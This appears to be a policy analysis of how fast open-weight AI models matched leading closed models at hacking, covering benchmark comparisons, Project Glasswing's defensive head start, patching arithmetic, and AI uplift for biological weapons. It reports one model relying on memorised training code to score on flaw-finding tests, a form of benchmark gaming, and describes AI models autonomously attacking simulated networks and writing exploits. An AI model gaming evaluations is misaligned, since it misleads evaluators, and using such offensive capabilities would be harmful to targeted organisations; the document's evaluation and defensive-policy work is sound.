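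Reliability probably matters more on a real network than in this test. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 10% of the time would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeded 70% of the time would need two. In The Last Ones, extra attempts only use more tokens. The designers built in a path to the goal, the network has no active defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. The owner of a real network might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

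UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, once somebody has given it initial access and told it to attack.

### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI's July 2026 study compared open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

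GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI combines these results into a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

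The lag seems to have shortened, but the evidence comes from only a few models. AISI ran the 2025 tests internally and has published little about them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly overstate how far behind they are. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

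The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table uses the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed and open-weight models compared | 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
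| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

Even $85 is a small sum for a criminal group that expects to profit from a successful attack, but the saving matters more to an attacker with many targets. A thousand attempts would cost $85,000 with either Opus model and about $1,200 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro would usually get less far.

### GLM-5.3 and the value of further training

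Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The weights came out about 4.7 months after Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had predicted that models of that level would be widely available in six to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as one, this happened just over three months after the prediction.

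Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. The company says hacking ability grew faster than it expected as it expanded this training. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks, so the improvement was probably not just a side effect of training it to program.

ExploitGym tests models on real flaws in widely used software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's earlier tests on a slightly larger version of the set, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15. GLM-5.3's success rate of 12% was closer to Mythos Preview's 17% than to Opus 4.6's 2%, although the two companies' set-ups differed.

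This matters for anyone who uses compute to predict a rival's progress. A regulator who looked only at the main stage of training would have seen no change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The further training also took compute, but Z.ai's model card doesn't give the amount.

One of Z.ai's headline results, GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, is less informative. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the best American models in the comparison. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym as essentially saturated, partly because some of its problems are badly specified. Several models have reached roughly the highest possible score, so the results don't show which is best. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says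 GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against its own model. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the rival models Anthropic had expected in April "have now arrived".

The main evidence comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 since-repaired flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

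In a separate Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded at none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Four successes are few, but the difference between a model that occasionally completes an exploit and one that never does is important because an attacker can often try again.

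Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several in a popular browser and combined them into a working exploit. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The test was more realistic than a benchmark, but it was a single session, and a professional chose the target.

CAISI's assessment in September was less favorable. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far but put it about four months behind the leading American systems. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a personal blog post, gives the underlying scores. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best American result was 44.4%.

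Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models available by September. They also counted success differently on ExploitBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gave partial credit for 16 intermediate abilities, so a model could score well without completing an exploit.

| Test | What counted | Open-weight model | Closed model |
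|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, May | Flaws fully exploited at least once over several trials | None reported | Mythos Preview: 21 of 41 |
| CAISI, July | Share of intermediate abilities reached | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Flaws fully exploited | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best American models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Anthropic, September, reported by Kumari | Attempts that produced a complete exploit | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
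| CAISI, September, reported by Vonk | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | GLM-5.3: 61.1% | Best American result: 100% |

Kimi K3 scored 32% when the testers gave partial credit but never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. So its success on The Last Ones didn't mean it could do everything Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 came closer on exploits, but the published results don't include an attempt at The Last Ones.

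Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was a large step up from GLM-5.2, and its four-month estimate implies that the model roughly matched American systems from the spring.

### Longer attacks

Open-weight models did worse when they had to plan a long attack and recover from mistakes. The AI security company Irregular tests this with multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of them, although it often got through the early stages. Irregular judged its technical skill on shorter tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but it fell behind in the multi-stage scenarios because it couldn't sustain its progress.

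In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result for an open-weight model. Closed models began to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so open-weight models were about eight months behind on this kind of work.

By then the leading closed models had become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that another leading closed model completed all 12 in its own assessment. The sets of scenarios were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap in results.

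GLM-5.3 also seems to have fallen short of Mythos Preview here. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's scenarios. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of its 13 scenarios, so it can't have completed more than 23% of its runs, assuming each scenario had the same number of runs. This comparison depends on the two sets of scenarios being similarly difficult.

Some test scores also overstate what models can do against unfamiliar software. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Having memorized the original code can help a model identify what someone has changed, but it would help less with a flaw that was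 already in the original.

In some of those runs, the model used memory only to support a finding it had already made. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear that memorisation makes the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Memorisation does make any score on public code less reliable as evidence of whether a model has reached an absolute threshold.

### New tests in November

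The testing company Vals built two simulated corporate networks and used them to compare a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI system available only to approved users. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing Wired, reports that the DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's system 81%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's system.

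In the harder scenario, a model had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. DeepSeek achieved 21 of the 31 objectives (68%) and OpenAI's system achieved 27 (87%). Most of the overall gap therefore seems to have come from this longer attack, which fits Irregular's findings. Two networks are too few to establish a general lag. OpenAI was already offering selected customers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

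Another test, by the Israeli security company A Security, put Chinese open-weight models ahead. It used web applications with 14 flaws each, newly generated so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models tested.

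With 14 flaws, the difference between 86% and 93% is a single flaw. The models also worked inside A Security's system, which gave each the same 100 leads to investigate. The task was narrow, and several models could do almost all of it. The comparison included closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic.

The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These costs leave out several parts of a full scan.

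### Was Mythos Preview overrated?

Followers matched Mythos Preview within months, which is less remarkable if the model was never a large advance. To measure the advance, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. It concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Epoch AI points out that sceptics who had seen little difference between the two models were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

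The index mostly measures the ability to write exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI found less evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that organisations reported rose sharply after its release, but so did spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily tested piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code. The security start-up AISLE claimed that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

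So attackers may have had access to much of the ability to find flaws before April 2026. The ability to turn those flaws into working exploits was new, and it is also where GLM-5.3 improved most.

Those gains were surprisingly fast given Epoch AI's result. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models were four to seven months behind the trend, open-weight models should have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 came close on one benchmark in less than five months.

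### What the lags imply about compute

The measured lags range from a little over three months to about eight:

| Ability | Comparable closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.3–3.6 months |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Writing complete browser exploits | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4.7 months |
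| Partial progress on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Early success on Irregular's scenarios | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 8 months |

These results are good evidence that open-weight models reached several fixed levels of hacking ability within months, but weaker evidence of a single, steady lag, because each row uses a different test and shows the best of several open-weight models.

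The lags are also shorter than one would expect from compute alone. At the rates in the main example, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 2. The lowest estimate of the American compute lead over China was a ratio of about 3, and Z.ai probably has much less compute than the leading American companies. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Anthropic's was more than 40 times as much.

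A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in four months on its own only if the compute requirement fell more than 300-fold a year. Even MIRI's average is far lower, at 60-fold, so something else must have helped. The further training that makes a model good at hacking may still be cheap enough for a small company, or Chinese developers may have learned from the outputs of American models. The test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

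### From tests to real attacks

GLM-5.3 is widely available, but running it costs money. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, although one user can download a model many times. The model has 753 billion parameters, so even when compressed to one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 750 gigabytes. That is far more than an ordinary laptop can run, but an attacker can rent suitable hardware.

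None of the tests measures how often such attacks would succeed against real organisations. The Last Ones and ExploitBench leave out much of what an attacker has to do, including choosing a target and avoiding detection. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has got in, while ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw. Criminals also need a way to profit from an attack without getting caught, and a better model may not help much with that.

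Early evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, which rivalled the early version of Mythos Preview, did not cause a catastrophe when OpenAI released it, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The finding doesn't show how much the agents helped the attackers or whether a Mythos-level model was involved.

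Organisations with known flaws and little monitoring are the most exposed to a follower's model. Epoch AI expects that once abilities like Mythos Preview's are widely available, software owners will have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

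## Project Glasswing: what defenders did before rivals caught up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release the model to the public. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using the model for serious attacks, and it expected other developers to build similar models soon. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that make widely used software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

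Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

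### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner had argued for this kind of head start in 2025, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. She thought this would fail because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compared it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. In that world, governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

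Toner proposed treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can prepare. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, and so does temporarily delaying model releases. Defenders can also use the time for work that doesn't involve AI, such as training power grid operators and planning how to recover from a large attack.

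Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that it produced 120 working exploits on ExploitGym, compared with Mythos Preview's 157. However, OpenAI restricted high-risk uses of its model. The open-weight GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, followed after 4.7 months. For that ability, even the low end of Graham's range was more than a month too long.

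Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start over users of GLM-5.3 was probably five to six months.

### What has to happen within the lag

A head start protects a computer only if someone finds the flaw, the software's maker releases a fix, and the computer's owner installs it before attackers get a capable model. Let *L* be the lag in months and *d* the number of months before a fix is available. After that, suppose owners fix a share *m* of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. When the follower catches up, the share still exposed is:

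exposed share = (1 − *m*)^(*L* − *d*)

Suppose 1,000 computers have the same flaw and the lag is six months. People who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If the maker takes three months and owners then patch 30% of the still-unpatched computers each month, 343 are still exposed when the follower catches up.

| Lag and time to produce a fix | Exposed if owners patch 30% a month | Exposed if owners patch 10% a month |
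|---|---|---|
| 6 months, fix available immediately | 118 | 531 |
| 6 months, fix after 3 months | 343 | 729 |
| 4.7 months, fix after 3 months | 545 | 836 |

These rates are illustrative, but under the formula, producing a fix a month sooner protects as many computers as extending the lead by a month. If the maker needed two weeks instead of three months to produce a fix, only 141 computers would remain exposed at the 30% rate. To get the same benefit from a longer lead, the leader would need to extend it by two and a half months. At the rates in the main example, that would require about 1.6 times its existing compute ratio.

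The calculation also assumes that defenders find the flaw at all. If they find only 80% of the flaws that the follower's model can exploit, an average of 474 computers in 1,000 are exposed to each flaw, rather than 343.

Patching leaves the follower's model as capable as before, but to break into a repaired computer, the model has to find a flaw that the defenders missed, which may require more skill. In effect, the threshold for a successful attack has risen on repaired computers and stayed the same on the others.

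How much this helps depends on whether the attacker needs to get into a particular computer. In the example, any one computer has a 34% chance of still being vulnerable. But an attacker who will settle for any victim can try ten computers at random, and the chance that at least one is vulnerable is over 98%.

### What the partner firms fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind popular websites, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious. Altogether, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

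Anthropic chose these examples, and a count of discoveries doesn't show how many the partners would have made anyway. Mosk's study offers a more independent test. It compares the flaws publicly disclosed by 13 partner firms (the launch partners and IBM) with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models, in the six months before and the six months after the launch.

The study uses difference-in-differences. It measures how much each group's disclosures changed and attributes the difference between those changes to access to Mythos Preview. This works only if both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. Their earlier trends were similar, and Mosk found no effect when he repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

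Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about 2.5 times their previous level. Most of the extra disclosures seem to have been new discoveries, because the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

The increase was only about 40% when Mosk compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China. That estimate is less certain, and it covers only April and May because some of those firms may have received access in June. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference, since the partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. The 26 firms could also use other American models, such as GPT-5.5, so the 40% figure may be closer to what Mythos Preview added for a firm that already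 had good AI tools.

The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because most are much smaller than the partners, and because Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government within two days and limits what they can share abroad. When Mosk included only the 27 Chinese technology firms he had identified by name, the increase was about 90%.

Not all the extra discoveries came from Mythos Preview. The partners' own staff found about 32 flaws per firm each month, up from four, but this rise accounted for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled. Independent researchers had no access to the model, but other AI tools probably helped them.

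Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. Using separate data from a company that reports flaws to software makers, he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But his data include only flaws that the makers eventually fixed and disclosed. The roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms were far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners said they had found, so many of those flaws may still have been unfixed.

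### Open-source software and slow updates

Anthropic used Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software for flaws, and published a running count of reports and fixes. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they have struggled to keep up with the reports. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had fixes, according to Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629.

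The share of reports with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one also grew, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over the same period, Anthropic sent maintainers between six and seven new reports for every fix released.

The backlog is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, so some may be mistaken. Many flaws were also recent enough that the usual 90 days had not passed. VulnCheck, a security company, questioned how complete Anthropic's public record was. Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories, but nearly three weeks after the count first appeared, the record showed 27 fixed flaws.

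A shortage of people explains much of the delay. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and judged 94% of those to be real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Companies repairing their own software moved faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used its publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

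A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it, and neither Anthropic's count nor Mosk's study measures installation. Mosk's data on Chinese products suggest that the delay can be long. Most of the exploited flaws in those products were in devices such as routers and cameras, and the first evidence of an attack typically appeared 175 days after the flaw was published. Many of those devices were probably still vulnerable after nearly six months, although some may never have received a fix and some attacks may have started earlier.

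A fix can also increase the risk to people who don't install it, because attackers can learn from the announcement where the flaw was. The share of the partners' flaws with public exploit code didn't change relative to the share at the large non-Chinese firms, so the number of such flaws grew roughly in line with disclosures.

### Whether attackers achieved less

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. They didn't exploit noticeably more of them after the launch, and the share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

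The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same relative to the large non-Chinese firms, while the number of disclosed flaws rose, so the lower share isn't evidence that attacks became rarer. If a firm goes from disclosing 100 flaws to disclosing 200, and attackers exploit two in each case, the share falls from 2% to 1%, but its customers face just as many exploited flaws. Mosk concludes that the additional flaws were ones attackers weren't yet using. Fixing them could prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell, and exploitation is so rare that his data could miss a moderate change in either direction.

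Most of the attacks in the study also happened before GLM-5.3's weights were available, so the study provides little evidence about how well the repaired software withstands attackers who have a model close to Mythos Preview.

In a one-day test, GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit from unknown flaws. Defenders had by then been able to use Mythos Preview for more than five months, so their repairs had not prevented a follower's model from exploiting that browser. The exploit may have taken the follower longer to build than it would have in April, but nobody has published a comparison.

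### Defenders outside the programme

Project Glasswing excluded most of the world's defenders, including independent researchers, smaller software companies and every firm in China and Russia. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. The policy journal Just Security reports that at least one group still gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

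Whether these restrictions made outsiders less safe depends on what they could have done with the model. The open-source backlog suggests that many maintainers would have gained little from finding flaws faster, because they couldn't fix the ones they already knew about. Companies that had their own engineers but no access could have gained much more. In the meantime, they could use weaker public models, which Anthropic says can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

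Some benefits reached outsiders. Mosk followed more than 7,000 independent researchers and found that those who had specialised in the partners' software began looking for flaws in other software. A researcher who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the 57% fall may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers kept working.

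The release of GLM-5.3 gave excluded defenders a strong model but no head start, because attackers could download it on the same day. More than five weeks later, on 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider group of security professionals, who have to apply for access.

Toner warned that a buffer might be too short, particularly if a new technique suddenly made already public models better at hacking. The further training that produced GLM-5.3 had a similar effect. She also warned that operators of critical infrastructure might find it very hard to overhaul their security. In the example, if owners patch 10% of the still-exposed computers each month, 531 out of 1,000 remain exposed after six months, even if the fix is available on the first day.

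## Biological weapons: a threshold that a leader's better models may not offset

A software company can send a fix to all its customers within hours, even if some are slow to install it. Stopping a disease takes longer. Someone has to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it, and people fall ill in the meantime.

Designing a vaccine was one of the quickest steps in the response to Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first mRNA vaccines were authorised in December. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days, unless it had also sped up testing and manufacturing.

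Biological weapons are therefore the extreme case in which a fixed threshold matters more than a lead. If a model enabled a small group to make and release a dangerous pathogen, the harm would depend on what the group could do and how well prepared everyone else was, and hardly at all on whether another country had a model a year ahead.

Pilz and colleagues make the same point about models that predict protein structure. Even a very capable one may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. They suggest that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that the spread of models in this field could be an unacceptable risk, even while the leader keeps its advantage. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict such capabilities before they spread.

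The compute ratio may also be a poor predictor of who can build specialised biological models. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of an early version of AlphaFold at about a thousandth of GPT-3's, although they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

### When more investment helps the defender

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides increase their investment in proportion, the side that benefits can change as investment grows.

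In their model of hacking, a piece of software has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The paper contrasts this with missiles fired at a warship. The defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target, and any missile that gets through hits the ship. The table assumes 100 software flaws, two interceptors for every missile and a 70% chance that each interceptor hits.

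| Flaws each side finds, or missiles fired | Flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles that hit the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 9.0 |

In the hacking model, growth helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who eventually finds every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe predict the same pattern for ground invasions, where a large enough army can cover the whole front. Missile attacks keep getting more destructive as both sides grow, because some missiles always get through and interceptors would probably get in one another's way if the defender tried to fill the sky with them.

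Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. In their model, the defender eventually wins if it can cover every possible line of attack and if covering a line of attack makes it nearly harmless. Both conditions look doubtful for pathogens when the defence consists of a separate vaccine or drug for each agent, because there are many possible agents and a vaccine design protects nobody until the vaccine is made and given to people.

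A large compute lead also helps less against biological weapons than in the hacking model. In that model, if an attacker can find ten flaws and a defender can find ten times as many, the defender finds all 100 and leaves the attacker with nothing to exploit. A leader with ten times as much compute as a terrorist group has no comparable way to remove every biological weakness the group might exploit.

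### A trial with 153 novices

This argument matters only if AI helps people make biological weapons. The best public evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants worked on separate tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

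Researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A one-person difference is no evidence that AI made participants worse at the tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

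Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility that AI has no effect or makes success less likely, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial.

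A small benefit could still matter if several groups attempted an attack. If ten groups each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 18%.

| Effect of AI on each group's chance | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.74 times (bottom of the interval) | 14% |
| No effect | 18% |
| 1.4 times (central estimate) | 25% |
| 2.62 times (top of the interval) | 42% |

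The 2% and the ten groups are invented, and an effect measured on single laboratory tasks may not carry over to a whole attack. But the calculation does not include the leader's compute or the quality of its best model.

The trial also provides little evidence about current models. Participants received the newest models it used, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last weeks. No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people will get better at using AI and developers will connect it to better tools.

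### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers set their own capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain an existing type of weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. CB-2 concerns new types of weapons and much more capable attackers.

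CB-1 resembles an earlier threshold called CBRN-3, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced the stricter safeguards meant for CBRN-3, and later described this as a precaution. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models from the same series with the classifiers off, and few completed the core tasks. This is consistent with the safeguards having come before the danger, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

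Anthropic's newer models have probably crossed the first threshold, CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's safety report) for Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed". According to the notes, the model could save even experts substantial time, though Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also treats its smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

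The second threshold, CB-2, used to cover models that could significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed it to cover models that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an updated threshold.

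The new wording appears to make a practical difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but don't meet the new definition. They might have met the old one. A model below CB-2 can therefore still make an attack easier, and a follower whose model reaches the same level can be dangerous without meeting any threshold Anthropic has set.

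Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached CB-2. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes exercises in which expert teams used the model on stand-in problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model.

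The teams' plans were less impressive, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. Participants' opinions of its usefulness are also weak evidence. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI found it less helpful as the eight weeks went on, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

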